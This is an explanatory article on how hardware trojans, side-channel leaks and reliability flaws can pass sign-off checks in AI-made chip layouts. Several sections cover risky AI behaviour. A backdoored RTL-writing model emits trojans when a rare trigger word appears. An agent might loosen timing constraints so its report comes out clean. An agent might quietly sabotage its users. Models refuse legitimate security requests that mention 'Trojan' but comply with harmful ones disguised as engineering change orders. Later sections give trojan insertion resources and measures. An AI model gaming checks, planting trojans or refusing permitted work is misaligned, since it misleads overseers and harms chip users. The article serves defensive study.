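# Hardware trojans and side channels in AI-made chip layouts that pass design-rule checks

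## From circuit description to approved layout

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors and several layers of metal wiring. Its layout is a file of flat shapes, arranged by layer, that fixes the position of every transistor and wire. A factory, called a foundry, makes the chip from this file. Before the design company sends the file to the foundry, its engineers run a series of checking programs in a last stage called sign-off. The programs check for shapes too narrow to manufacture, wires that join the wrong points, signals that arrive late and cells that receive too little voltage.

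A layout can pass all of these checks and still contain a hardware trojan (a deliberate, harmful change to the circuit), leak an encryption key through its power use, or wear out years too early. Engineers knew of these problems before AI tools began to place and wire chips, but they now use the same older programs to check those tools' layouts. How much a passing result shows about a layout's safety depends on what each program tests.

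### One encryption block, from code to silicon

Silicon Sprint's *AUC ASIC Design Workshop* is a public course that takes a small encryption block through the whole process. The block performs AES-128, the Advanced Encryption Standard with a 128-bit key. The course uses LibreLane, an open-source package that runs the necessary programs in a fixed order, and a 130-nanometre manufacturing process from the foundry SkyWater.

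The work starts from code at the register-transfer level (RTL). A register is a group of flip-flops, small circuits that each store one bit and update it when the clock ticks. RTL code specifies the value each register stores at each tick, but not where components sit on the chip or how wires connect them physically. The AES block's clock ticks every 25 nanoseconds, or 40 million times a second.

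A synthesis program turns the RTL into a netlist, which lists the circuit's gates and the connections between them but not their positions. The gates come from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made layouts of equal height for inverters, AND gates, flip-flops and similar components. The same RTL can produce very different netlists. In Silicon Sprint's *Module 1*, the instructors ran nine synthesis settings on the same RTL and got nine netlists. Four met the clock deadline in an early estimate, and these ranged from 18,148 to 34,288 gates. The course continued with one that had 24,181 gates.

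The next step, the floorplan, fixes the block's outline and the metal grid that supplies power. The instructors sized the outline so that the cells would fill 40% of it, leaving plenty of room for wires; Schaumont's *Building Cryptographic ASICs with Open Source Design Tools* gives 70–80% as typical. The program then places the cells. *Secure Physical Design*, by Dey, Park and colleagues, divides this step into a loose first placement, a check for overlapping cells and a final detailed placement. Clock-tree synthesis adds a branching network that carries the clock signal to the block's 2,995 flip-flops at nearly the same time. Routing first gives each connection a rough path through the metal layers, then draws the exact wires.

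The layout tool adds many cells that are not in the RTL. Silicon Sprint's *Module 4* reports that the finished block contains 3,619 buffers (cells that pass a signal on unchanged) used only for the clock network or to fix timing, 959 diodes that protect transistors during manufacture, and 97,238 filler cells. The fillers perform no logic, but they close the gaps in each row to keep the power rails and the doped silicon underneath continuous. They take up about 52% of the total cell area. All of these added cells are legitimate, so a cell's absence from the RTL is not evidence of tampering.

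Finally, a program writes the layout as a GDSII file, the format that foundries accept. In the course, two programs write this file independently, and a shape-by-shape comparison of their outputs found no differences for the AES block. The foundry uses the file to make photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer, and prints the layers onto silicon one after another. The AES block goes through this last stage as part of a larger chip called Caravel.

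Little of this process needs a person. The developers of OpenROAD, the open-source program used for placement and routing in the course, describe a flow from RTL to layout in 24 hours with no human in the loop. In such a flow, the sign-off checks may be the only review a layout gets.

Sign-off also checks only the layout file, so its reports cannot reveal later changes to the masks. Many design companies own no factory, and Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues point out in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* that such a company has no guarantee of what the foundry made.

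### What each check takes in, compares and reports

| Check | Takes in | Compares | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design-rule check (DRC) | Layout file; the foundry's rule file | Widths, spacings, overlaps and densities of shapes with the foundry's limits | Number, type and place of violations |
| Layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) | Layout file; netlist after routing | Devices and connections in the layout with those in the netlist | A match, or a list of differences |
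| Static timing analysis | Netlist; cell delays; wire resistance and capacitance; timing constraints | Arrival time of each signal with its deadline | Margin on the worst paths; list of failing paths |
| Power analysis | Netlist; capacitances; switching activity; clock frequency; voltage | Estimated power with the power budget | Watts for each part of the design |
| Voltage-drop analysis | Resistance of the power grid; current that the cells draw | Voltage at the cells with the permitted minimum | Average and worst drop |
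| Electromigration analysis | Wire dimensions and currents; the foundry's current limits | Current density in each wire with the limit for an assumed temperature and lifetime | Wires over the limit |

DRC checks only geometry. Under SkyWater PDK's *Summary of Key Periphery Rules*, for instance, a wire on the first metal layer must be at least 0.140 micrometres wide and at least 0.140 micrometres from its neighbour. LibreLane runs two DRC programs because each misses violations that the other finds. The report for the AES block ends with a count of zero violations.

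A related check covers damage during manufacture, when a long wire can collect enough electric charge to break through the thin oxide under a transistor's gate. The check limits the antenna ratio, which Silicon Sprint's *Module 3* defines as the metal area connected to a gate divided by the area of the gate oxide. The example report in LibreLane's *Newcomers’ Tutorial* includes a wire with a ratio of 573, above the limit of 400. LibreLane repairs such a wire by adding a diode beside the gate to drain the charge.

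A layout with a missing contact or a duplicated transistor can satisfy every geometric rule. LVS checks for such errors in two steps. First, a program reconstructs the circuit from the shapes, identifying the transistors and the points that the metal joins. A second program then compares this circuit with the netlist to find shorts (wires that touch but should not), opens (missing connections) and missing devices. For the AES block, the result across 27,332 connections and more than 135,000 cells was "Circuits match uniquely".

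Synopsys, a vendor of chip-design software, defines a clean layout-versus-schematic (LVS) result as showing only that devices and connections match. Comparing device properties is optional and allows a tolerance. mflowgen's *Layout-vs-Schematic (LVS)*, written for another design toolchain, also requires design-rule checking (DRC) and LVS to run on the same file. Otherwise, the checks could show that one layout is manufacturable and another matches the netlist, without establishing both for the same layout.

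LVS compares the layout with the netlist that exists after routing, which includes all the buffers the layout tool has added. When the course instructors added buffers in a late edit, the new buffers appeared in both the layout and the netlist, so they matched. LVS therefore shows that the layout agrees with the final netlist, but it does not show that the netlist still does what the RTL describes.

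Equivalence checking mathematically proves that two descriptions of a circuit compute the same logic function. In the ocdcpro guide to LibreLane, it compares the RTL with the gate-level netlist. The step is off by default, according to LibreLane's *Built-in Flows and their Configuration Variables*, and the configuration for the AES block does not turn it on.

#### Timing and slack

Static timing analysis adds up delays. A signal leaves one flip-flop at a clock tick, passes through gates and wires, and must reach the next flip-flop shortly before the following tick. The margin by which it does so is the slack:

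slack = clock period − clock skew − flip-flop delay − delay of gates and wires − setup time

Clock skew is the difference between when the tick reaches each of the two flip-flops. The flip-flop delay is how long the first one takes to show its new value after the tick, and the setup time is how long the data must stay unchanged before the next tick. Negative slack is a timing violation.

Schaumont works through a real report for the AES S-box, the part of the cipher that replaces each byte with another. The clock period is 5 nanoseconds and the setup time is 0.13, so the data must arrive by 4.87. On the slowest path, the signal enters at an input pin, crosses twelve gates and arrives at 3.51, which leaves a slack of 1.36 nanoseconds. Signals can also arrive too early and overwrite a value that the next flip-flop is still reading. To prevent this, the delay of gates and wires must be at least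 the hold time (how long data must stay unchanged after the clock tick) plus the skew minus the flip-flop delay.

Timing analysis takes the latest arrival time among the inputs of every gate in the netlist and adds the gate's delay, without simulating any data. This makes it a thorough check of timing, since it does not depend on anyone choosing good test inputs, but it also ignores the purpose of each path. A wire that carries a secret key to an output pin has positive slack if the key arrives on time. LibreLane's own tutorial says that timing analysis "tells nothing about the correctness of that function".

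Delays change with temperature, supply voltage and small manufacturing variations, so engineers repeat the analysis at several extremes, called corners. The AES course uses nine corners, which combine three transistor conditions (slow at 100 °C and 1.60 volts, typical at 25 °C and 1.80 volts, and fast at −40 °C and 1.95 volts) with three assumptions about the wires. To model the wires, an extraction program first breaks them into 161,601 segments and calculates the resistance and capacitance of each.

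The first full analysis of the AES block found no late or early signals. The worst slack was 0.97 nanoseconds for late arrival and 0.10 nanoseconds for early arrival. But 15 pins exceeded the limit on how slowly a signal may rise or fall, and 4 outputs had to drive too much capacitance. In an engineering change order (ECO), a small late edit to a nearly finished layout, the instructors added 14 buffers and rerouted only the affected wires. Two slow signals and one overloaded output remained. The course continued without fixing them, and Silicon Sprint shows a closing summary with passes for the antenna check, LVS and DRC, which would not reveal these three violations.

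People also choose the limits. During placement and routing, the instructors allowed a signal 0.75 nanoseconds to rise or fall. They relaxed this to 1.5 nanoseconds for sign-off, which is acceptable because the cell library's data are valid up to that limit. But the number of violations in a sign-off report depends on constraints that somebody wrote, and a wrong constraint can produce a clean report for a faulty circuit.

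#### Power, voltage drop and electromigration

Every time a wire switches between 0 and 1, it uses a little energy. According to the Cornell ECE 6745 course, a power-analysis program combines each wire's switching activity and capacitance with the clock frequency and the voltage. The AES block draws an estimated 18.6 milliwatts in its most demanding corner, of which the logic gates account for 41.3% and the clock network for 27.9%. The switching activity is often an assumption; Knechtel and colleagues set it to a default of 0.2 for all inputs in their 7-nanometre experiments. The result is an average, which is suitable for choosing a battery or a heat sink but doesn't show how the power differs between one encryption key and another.

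Voltage-drop analysis, also called IR-drop analysis, calculates how much voltage is lost as current flows through the resistance of the power grid. In the AES block, the worst cell receives 0.8 millivolts less than the nominal 1.60 volts, a drop of 0.05%. The course gives 2–5% as the usual industry limit. The analysis is static, so it models a steady current and ignores short surges.

Electromigration is slow damage in which a dense current pushes metal atoms along a wire until, after months or years, the wire thins and breaks or grows into its neighbour. Dey and colleagues place a first electromigration check at the stage when engineers plan the power grid. The full list of steps for the AES block includes a voltage-drop report but no electromigration analysis, so the block passed sign-off without one. That is tolerable in a teaching exercise, but it shows that "passed sign-off" means only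 that a design passed whatever checks a given team ran.

### Trojans, bugs and weaknesses

Most hardware trojans have two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger activates the trojan, usually under some rare condition, such as one particular input value or a long count of events. The payload does the harm, such as sending out a key, corrupting a result or stopping the chip. Until the trigger fires, the chip behaves normally. ISPD's *Advanced Security Closure of Physical Layouts* (2022), written by the organisers of a layout-security contest, lists outside suppliers of ready-made blocks, dishonest designers, and staff who make the masks or chips among the people who could introduce a trojan. Some of these people act before sign-off and others after it.

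A trojan differs from a design bug in intent. If the finished AES block has a connection from the key register to an output pin, that connection is a trojan if someone put it there to steal keys, but a bug if a designer used it for debugging and forgot to remove it. The transistors and every sign-off report may be identical in both cases.

A block with an unintended weakness has no such connection and encrypts correctly, but an attacker can still learn the key from its physical behaviour, such as its power use, timing or electromagnetic radiation. A physical quantity that reveals the key in this way is called a side channel. Dey and colleagues trace the subject to 1996, when the cryptographer Paul Kocher published a timing attack on several ciphers; Kocher later showed that power consumption also depends on the data a circuit processes. Dey and colleagues argue that a netlist that is secure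 in theory can become insecure once it has a layout, because cell positions and the electrical properties of wires do not exist before then.

Engineers often look for these kinds of defects by comparing a design, layout or finished chip with a trusted one, called a golden model. LVS works this way, with the final netlist as the reference. Such a comparison finds only differences, so it can't catch a defect that is also in the reference.

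### Listed and unlisted properties

Each sign-off check tests a property that somebody has specified, such as a minimum spacing or a clock deadline, and many different layouts can pass every check. The nine synthesis runs, for example, included four netlists of very different size that all met the clock deadline. Placement and routing allow far more variation, since a tool can move cells and redraw wires in many ways without breaking a rule.

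Passing sign-off shows that a layout belongs to this large set. Concluding that the layout also has some other property requires a separate argument that every layout in the set has it. For instance, if a trusted party supplied the netlist, a clean LVS result excludes transistors that the netlist lacks. For most security properties, no such argument exists. Dey and colleagues, for example, advise placing an AES module far from a chip's power-supply pins to make its power use harder for an attacker to measure, but a layout can be free of DRC, LVS and timing errors whether the module is beside the pins or far from them.

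Empty space is another unlisted property, and no standard sign-off check counts the empty placement sites an attacker could use. For their contest, Knechtel and colleagues prepared a 7-nanometre AES layout of 263,618 cells that met its timing limits. They counted exploitable regions, which are runs of at least 20 adjoining empty sites, enough to hold a known trojan. These regions contained 662,065 sites, 460,741 of them in the largest region. The contest rules excluded the filler cells that would normally occupy such gaps, but fillers offer little protection because an attacker can remove them without disturbing the circuit.

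Even the listed properties hold only under the conditions that the engineers assumed. The timing result for the AES block covers supply voltages from 1.60 to 1.95 volts. An attacker who briefly drops the voltage below that range slows the gates and can cause timing errors that the analysis correctly ruled out for normal operation.

The obvious remedy is to add more checks. The ISPD organisers note that layout tools have traditionally optimised power, performance and area, and they propose "security closure", a further sign-off stage for attacks. This helps with any property that someone can define precisely and measure on a layout file, such as the number of empty sites. Checking that a layout "contains no unwanted function" is much harder, because that covers circuits nobody has thought of yet.

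An approved layout can therefore still contain three kinds of defect. The first is hidden function, where logic such as a trojan does something the designers did not ask for. The second is leakage, where the intended circuit reveals secrets through a side channel without any extra logic. The third is poor reliability, where a chip works when tested but fails early in use, either because someone weakened it on purpose or because a tool left too little margin where no check measured it.

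## What AI layout tools optimise and how unwanted features could enter

Many layouts of one circuit would pass sign-off, and an AI layout tool searches among them for one with a good score. A property that does not affect the score can come out well or badly by chance. Someone with access to the tool can also deliberately add an unwanted feature. Both risks depend on what the score measures and how much of the design the tool can change. Some tools only place large blocks, while the newest ones run a series of design programs, including those that make late edits.

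### Reinforcement learning for large blocks

Google has published the score that its tool AlphaChip works towards. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained a neural network to place macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories, one at a time on a grid. Once all the macros are in place, a simpler method roughly positions clusters of standard cells by treating wires as springs that pull connected parts together. The network's actions earn nothing until the last macro, when the reward is:

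reward = −wire length − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, explains how to calculate these terms. For wire length, the program draws the smallest rectangle around the points a wire must join, then adds the rectangle's width and height in grid cells. For points at grid positions (2, 3), (5, 7) and (4, 1), the result is (5 − 2 + 1) + (7 − 1 + 1) = 11. For congestion, the program estimates how much of each grid cell's wiring capacity a simple routing would use, then averages the most crowded 10% of cells. Density is how full the grid cells are, and the network may not choose a position that would fill a cell beyond 60%.

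Engineers care more about power, speed and area than about these three quantities. But a commercial tool needs many hours, sometimes more than a day, to measure power, speed and area for one layout, and the network needs hundreds of thousands of examples. The reward therefore has to be something a computer can calculate in milliseconds. After the network finishes, a commercial tool places the standard cells properly. The 2021 paper compares the results for five blocks on timing, area, power, wire length and congestion, so neither the training nor the final evaluation measured leakage of secrets.

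AlphaChip's layouts are in real products. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, count 10 layouts in Google's AI processor TPU v5e, 15 in TPU v5p, 25 in the later Trillium and 7 in the Axion general-purpose processor. They also state that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each new TPU generation. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, dispute that AlphaChip is superior. On their test designs, human experts and simulated annealing, a decades-old random search that minimises the same three measures, still beat the latest AlphaChip with much less computing.

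### Settings search and diffusion models

Synopsys introduced another kind of tool, DSO.ai, in 2020. It searches over the settings of ordinary layout programs, using the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next. Silicon Sprint's instructors did a small version of this by hand when they compared nine synthesis settings for the AES block. Engineers give such tools a design, a set of constraints and targets for power, performance and area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. Cadence, another large vendor, sells similar software. In 2023 and 2024, both companies announced that, by their own counts, customers had completed hundreds of chip designs with these tools.

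Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, start with random positions and turn them into a layout over many small steps. *Chip Placement with Diffusion Models* (2024) guides those steps with a weighted sum of two costs:

guidance cost = *w*₁ × overlap + *w*₂ × wire length

The overlap term sums the squared overlap distance over every pair of objects, so it is zero when nothing overlaps. The wire length term is the same rectangle measure AlphaChip uses. *EGGPlacer* (2026), a newer diffusion tool, adds a temperature term and a better estimate of wire length. It achieved the lowest average routed wire length and peak temperature of the methods in its full comparison. Since heat speeds up electromigration, the temperature term may also help a chip last longer, but it does not address hidden circuits.

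*EGGPlacer* adds its extra terms without retraining the underlying model, and Mirhoseini and colleagues describe AlphaChip's reward as easy to extend. Developers could therefore add a security property that a computer can calculate quickly, such as the number of exploitable regions once a layout includes standard cells. They could not add a term for hidden function, because nobody can define it precisely enough.

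### The agents of 2026

The newest tools put a large language model in charge of existing design software. Such an agent writes a script, runs a program, reads the report and decides what to change before the next run. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) compares those of the three dominant vendors:

- Cadence's InnoStack runs parallel experiments from synthesis to engineering change orders.
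- Synopsys's implementation agents operate its layout program, Fusion Compiler.
- Siemens's Fuse coordinates at least nine tools, including Aprisa for layout and Calibre for sign-off.

Synopsys has also announced Autopilot, a platform with seven specialised agents. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reported in September that the company planned to make it generally available by the end of the year.

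The largest speed gains that vendors advertise are for RTL. Cadence claims its agents validate RTL more than 40 times faster, and Synopsys claims up to 50 times. The figures for layout are smaller and harder to compare. Some customers of Cadence's ViraStack, which handles custom and analogue circuits, report a three- to tenfold increase in productivity. The chairman of the Chinese vendor Empyrean says one layout task now takes one week instead of four. Tom's Hardware notes that all the speed figures come from vendors or their customers and use different baselines. The vendors' "autonomy levels" do not follow a common standard either.

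Older, deterministic programs, which always give the same result for the same input, still check what the agents produce. In *The Dawn of Agentic EDA*, Zang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that this answers a common objection to using language models in chip design, that their outputs are guesses. They say an agent only proposes scripts, and a timing analyser or design-rule checker then accepts or rejects the outcome. People also keep control of the main decisions. Anand Thiruvengadam of Synopsys told Tom's Hardware that "the crucial approval checkpoints are still going to be human-driven".

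Zang and colleagues are right about the properties that the programs test. A layout with a design-rule violation will fail however confidently a model proposed it. But a deterministic program that does not measure leakage will never detect it. A human reviewer who sees mainly those programs' reports at the checkpoint is likely to miss it too.

Zang and colleagues report that, by the end of 2025, no language-model agent had taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out (when the design goes to the foundry) without human help. Two later projects came closer. OpenAI used AI in the implementation and verification of its Jalapeño chip, which reached tape-out nine months after the initial design, but people remained responsible for the architecture. The start-up Architect Labs says that its AI wrote and verified the logic of its Redwood chip from a specification by two human architects. Tom's Hardware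 notes that Redwood has never been manufactured and runs only on an FPGA, a chip that users can reconfigure.

### What the scores leave out

None of these published objectives contains a term for leakage or hidden function. Suppose a design has two memories of the same size with nearly identical connections, and only one stores encryption keys. Swapping their positions hardly changes the wire length, congestion or density in AlphaChip's objective, so the two layouts would score about the same. If one position is beside the power-supply pins, however, the swap could make it much easier or harder for an attacker to measure the power use of the memory that holds the keys.

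Similarly, the density term discourages overfilled grid cells, but the reward does not depend on whether the remaining empty space forms runs of 20 or more sites. The objective can even conflict with Dey and colleagues' advice to keep an AES block away from the supply pins, if placing the block near those pins gives the shortest wires.

These omissions predate AI tools. Simulated annealing in Cheng and colleagues' study minimised the same quantities. AI tools automate more decisions and add components, such as trained models, that an attacker could target.

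An unwanted feature could enter an AI-made layout in four ways: someone tampers with a tool or script, someone poisons a model's training data, optimisation produces the feature by accident, or an AI agent works against its users. The evidence is much stronger for some of these routes than for others.

### Tampered tools and scripts

In 2008, well before AI layout, Roy, Koushanfar and Markov argued in *Circuit CAD Tools as a Security Threat* that an attacker could insert a trojan at nearly any stage from logic synthesis to design for test, the step that adds circuitry for testing the finished chip. The attacker could alter the design tool itself or the scripts that run it. Scripts are the easier target with commercial software, because an attacker can change them without the tool's source code. Later layout programs would process the trojan like any other part of the circuit. The paper is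 a short abstract with examples from cryptographic circuits and reports no measurements.

*CAD-Base* (Basu, Saeed and colleagues, 2019) examines the design process stage by stage and tests several attacks. It considers two possible culprits: a software company that competes with its customers' designs, and a government that forces a domestic supplier to ship a malicious tool. Customers would find it hard to notice malicious changes to a tool because they normally receive only compiled software, and the program file for one commercial layout tool was about 400 megabytes.

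Basu and colleagues modified an open-source high-level synthesis tool, which turns software-like code into RTL, so that it added trojans to benchmark designs. The trojans increased circuit area by less than 5% on average. Equivalence checking between the RTL and the gates would not reveal them because they are already in the RTL. Logic that a malicious tool adds in the next step, from RTL to gates, is much easier to find. The researchers rate the impact of that attack as low because equivalence checking normally catches it.

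The researchers demonstrated two ways to make a chip unreliable during placement and routing. In the first, a script rerouted wires, which increased crosstalk, the interference between neighbouring wires. More pairs of wires exceeded the crosstalk threshold in every design they tried, including the ARM Cortex-M0 processor. In the second, they removed 38 pairs of vertical links from the processor's power grid. A standard voltage-drop program clearly showed the weakened areas, so the check worked when it received the true layout.

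Basu and colleagues propose that a malicious layout tool could avoid such checks by writing two netlists, a clean one for timing analysis and equivalence checking, and another for LVS that matches the altered layout. They suggest that the same trick could hide a full trojan. They describe this attack but do not build or demonstrate it.

They say that comparing the clean netlist with the final layout would require software that recovers a netlist from a GDSII file, and that no such software exists. But the first half of LVS already reconstructs a transistor-level circuit from the shapes in that file, so an LVS run against the clean netlist should reveal the added logic. The attack works only if LVS and equivalence checking receive different netlists and nobody notices, which is a reason to control the files and keep the checking tools independent of the layout tool.

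A company that adopts AI agents is still exposed to this route, because the agents run the same programs through the same kind of scripts. The agents may also produce far more scripts than engineers have time to read, which would make a few harmful lines easier to overlook. None of the experiments above tested that situation.

### Poisoned models

An attacker can also hide instructions in a trained model. *RTL-Breaker* (2024) demonstrated this for language models that write RTL. Poisoned examples in the training data made the model produce harmful output when a request contained certain rare words, and normal code otherwise. The harmful designs could contain a trojan or just be worse, for example with a slow adder in place of a fast one. These designs still passed VerilogEval, a benchmark that tests whether generated code is valid and behaves correctly.

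The attack inserts the trojan in the RTL, before any layout exists. The trojan can still reach the layout because synthesis and placement tools implement whatever the RTL describes. Equivalence checking will not detect it if the reference contains the trojan.

*Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) reviews two defences that researchers have since developed. SafeTune filters training data and monitors requests, which reduces the attack's success rate to 33%. Semantic Consensus Decoding extracts the core functional requirements from a request and generates code from those alone if the full request would give a very different design. This brings the observed success rate close to zero, but it assumes that attackers put their triggers in descriptive words, and a careful attacker might put them in the functional requirements instead.

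A poisoned placement model could choose harmful positions when given a particular circuit, but it could not write a trojan, because it outputs only macro positions. Google released pre-trained weights for AlphaChip in 2024, and Cheng and colleagues note that two important parts of its public software are available only in compiled form. Outside users therefore depend on files they cannot easily inspect. *RTL-Breaker* did not test a placement model. Attacks on models that detect hard-to-print patterns do not test one either, because those models inspect layouts rather than create them.

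### By-products of optimisation

An AI tool can produce a layout with a security weakness without anyone acting maliciously. *DiversePlace* (2026) describes the underlying problem in reinforcement learning, where placement tools optimise substitute measures because the final results are not available during training. The layout with the best training score may therefore not be the best one after routing. *DiversePlace* covers ordinary quality, such as timing and power, and does not measure security. The problem is worse for side-channel leakage, because the training score doesn't include even a rough substitute for it.

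Leakage and early wear could plausibly arise by accident because they can result from where a tool puts cells and wires. An accidental trojan is much less likely because a working one needs a trigger and a payload that fit together. The extra gates and wires would also increase area and power, so adding them would worsen the result for an optimiser set to reduce both. A hidden function is more likely to appear by accident through AI-written RTL, where a model might copy a debugging connection from its training data and leave it in the design.

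An agent could also improve a report without improving the layout. Engineers sometimes relax a sign-off limit for good reasons, as the AES course did for slow signals. But if an agent can edit constraints and stops when no violations remain, loosening a limit may be the quickest way to finish. The timing program would correctly report that the layout meets the new limit. Keeping the constraint files outside the agent's control would prevent this failure.

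### Agents that work against their users

An AI agent might instead do poor work on purpose or plant a harmful feature without telling its users. Such a feature would also have to survive the later design stages. The work on tampered tools and poisoned models is not evidence that an AI agent would do this, because a person planned the harm in each case.

An agent with no such tendency can still do damage if someone misleads it. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) discusses HarmChip, a benchmark of 120 hardware threats. Models often refused legitimate security work because a request contained a word such as "Trojan", yet they complied with harmful requests that looked like routine engineering. Some of these were disguised as engineering change orders, which are a normal task for the new implementation agents.

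The same review describes several trojans that people have produced with AI. In one international contest, entrants with little hardware experience used language models to insert serious trojans into designs. A system called TrojanGYM repeatedly rewrote its trojans until 83% escaped an AI detector. These cases concern RTL or netlists, and in each a person set out to create a trojan. None involves a trojan produced by a placement or routing tool, but the review is about language models, so such a case could exist elsewhere.

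### Tools that only move cells

The objection that a layout tool cannot add a function because it only moves cells is largely correct for AlphaChip's neural network. The network receives a fixed netlist and returns positions for the macros in it. If the macros and connections stay the same, the circuit should compute the same logic.

However, the positions of cells and wires affect more than logic. In their crosstalk experiment, Basu and colleagues changed only the wire routes, but enough interference between wires can delay a signal and cause a wrong result. Moving cells can also expose a secret through power use or leave room for someone at the foundry to add a trojan. The objection therefore applies to hidden functions but has little bearing on leakage or reliability.

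It also does not describe a complete layout flow. After AlphaChip has placed the macros, other programs continue to change the circuit to meet its timing and power targets. Their edits differ in how much they could alter:

| Edit | Change to the netlist | Change to the logic |
|---|---|---|
| Move a macro or cell | None | None |
| Replace a gate with a stronger or weaker version | A different cell type | None, if the library describes both versions correctly |
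| Insert a buffer | An extra cell and connection | None, if the buffer only passes a signal on |
| Restructure logic | Different gates and connections | None, if the tool works correctly |
| Make a late edit from a script | Whatever the script specifies | Possibly a new function, since engineers also use late edits to correct logic errors |

Most of these edits are harmless and necessary, like the thousands of buffers that the layout tool added to the AES block. But a program that can insert a buffer or rebuild a group of gates could also insert other cells. Only its code, or the script that controls it, restricts it to changes that preserve the circuit's function. An agent that writes those scripts has the same freedom unless its operators limit the commands it can use.

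LVS does not enforce that restriction, because the layout and the final netlist still match if a tool adds an unwanted gate to both. Equivalence checking against the original RTL can find a change in function if engineers run it on the final netlist and the RTL is trustworthy. It is harder to ensure that the RTL is trustworthy when AI agents write it too, as Cadence's ChipStack and Synopsys's agents now do.

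## Hidden circuits in layouts that break no design rule

A hardware trojan can consist of ordinary library cells joined by wires of legal width and spacing. DRC does not reject such a circuit, because its rules cover shapes, not what the circuit does. Most research on adding a trojan to a finished layout assumes an attacker at the foundry, who receives the approved file and changes it before the photomasks are made. The design company has finished its LVS and equivalence checks by then, so the new circuit does not need to match a netlist. But it has to fit into the space the layout tool left unused, and the altered chip must still be manufacturable, fast enough and ready on time.

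### What an added circuit needs

According to *TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), most trojans need a layout with open placement sites, free routing tracks and timing slack. A placement site is a slot of fixed width in a row of cells, and a standard cell fills one or more sites. A routing track is a lane in a metal layer that can carry a wire. Trojans need slack because connecting one to an existing wire adds capacitance, which slows the signal on that wire. If the path has 30 picoseconds of slack and loses 10, timing analysis still finds no violation.

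A shortage of one resource can make the attacker use more of the others. If the empty sites are scattered, the attacker must split the trojan and join its parts with long wires, which use more tracks and add delay. *ICAS* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues) calls an insertion trivial when the whole trojan fits into one connected group of empty sites, difficult when it needs several groups, and impossible when the layout has too few empty sites in total. The last case will be rare for small trojans, since cells typically fill only 60–70% of the sites.

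An attacker could also make space by moving existing cells. Trippel and colleagues considered this extremely challenging, because moving one cell can force others to move, break a design rule or disrupt the timing. Moving cells also takes time, and a foundry usually has about three months to deliver. They therefore mainly measured space that was already open. A later contest tested whether moving cells is that hard.

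### Measuring the room in a layout

ICAS, short for IC Attack Surface, is a program that takes a finished layout, a list of sensitive wires and descriptions of particular trojans, and counts the ways to add each trojan. It uses three measures:

- Trigger space is the size of each connected group of open sites. ICAS counts a site with a removable filler cell as open.
- Net blockage is how much of a sensitive wire's surface other wires and cells already cover, which leaves fewer points where a trojan could connect.
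- Route distance is the horizontal plus vertical distance from an open region to a sensitive wire, compared with the lengths of the other wires in the layout.

A wire has four sides within its own metal layer, plus a top and a bottom, so ICAS weights the two parts of net blockage accordingly:

net blockage = 2/3 × blocked share of the sides + 1/3 × blocked share of the top and bottom

For example, if other wires block 90% of the sides and 60% of the top and bottom, the net blockage is 60% + 20% = 80%. ICAS counts a region and a wire as a possible attack if the region is large enough and the wire is less than 100% blocked. For trojans that must also keep up with the chip's clock, the distance between the region and the wire may be at most three standard deviations above the average wire length.

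Trippel and colleagues applied the program to four trojans from earlier research, whose sizes differ by a factor of more than 100:

| Trojan | Cells | Placement sites | Must keep pace with the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2, analogue version | 2 | 20 | No |
| Privilege escalation | 25 | 342 | Yes |
| A2, digital version | 91 | 1,444 | Yes |
| Key leak | 187 | 2,553 | Yes |

The 20-site threshold for an exploitable region comes from the smallest entry. Knechtel and colleagues count such regions across neighbouring rows, but treat two regions as separate if only a single site joins them. This measure is simpler than ICAS because it does not depend on a particular trojan or on the position of sensitive wires. It shows how much room an attacker has in general, but not whether a specific circuit can reach a specific key register.

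In their AES-128 layout, cells occupy 67.34% of the sites, which is normal. The exploitable regions contain 662,065 empty sites, about 70% of them in a single region, while the median region has only 29. The key-leaking trojan in the table needs 2,553 sites, so the largest region has room for about 180 copies. This comparison is rough because the trojan's size comes from a 45-nanometre process and the layout from a 7-nanometre one.

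The layout also has plenty of the other two resources. About 64% of its routing tracks are free, and its slowest path has 34 picoseconds of slack, a fifth of the 170-picosecond clock period. The organisers deliberately did not fully optimise the layout, so that both sides in their contest would have room to make changes. They argue that tight schedules leave many commercial layouts in a similar state.

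Layouts with similar occupancy can have their free space arranged differently. The contest's layout for another cipher, MISTY, has almost the same occupancy, at 68.77%, but its largest exploitable region holds only 23% of the sites in such regions. An attacker would still have 5,932 adjoining sites to use in that region.

### Very small triggers

A2, a trojan from 2016, shows how little space an attacker may need. Its analogue trigger responds to a gradually changing voltage instead of counting in zeros and ones. A capacitor gains a little charge each time a chosen wire switches, and the charge leaks away between switches. Only a rapid series of switches raises the voltage far enough to fire the trojan, which then changes the bit that stores a processor's privilege level. An attacker's program can cause that series with ordinary instructions and gain full control of the machine, but normal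 software is very unlikely to fire the trojan by chance.

*T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) describes A2 as two added cells, one capacitor and one logic gate. The digital version in the table needs about 72 times as many sites. A2 is hard to prevent with any defence that fills empty space, because a layout with thousands of cells will almost always have 20 empty sites somewhere, which is enough for A2.

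HAMLOCK (2026) divides an attack between a neural network and the chip that runs it. The attacker adjusts the network slightly so that a few neurons produce unusually high values when an input contains a chosen pattern. One small circuit on the chip watches for those values. A second circuit then alters the network's final scores, and the chip gives a wrong answer. Someone who inspects only the network will not find the complete attack, because the answer is changed in hardware. However, the attacker must alter both the network and the chip.

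### Defenders against attackers at 7 nanometres

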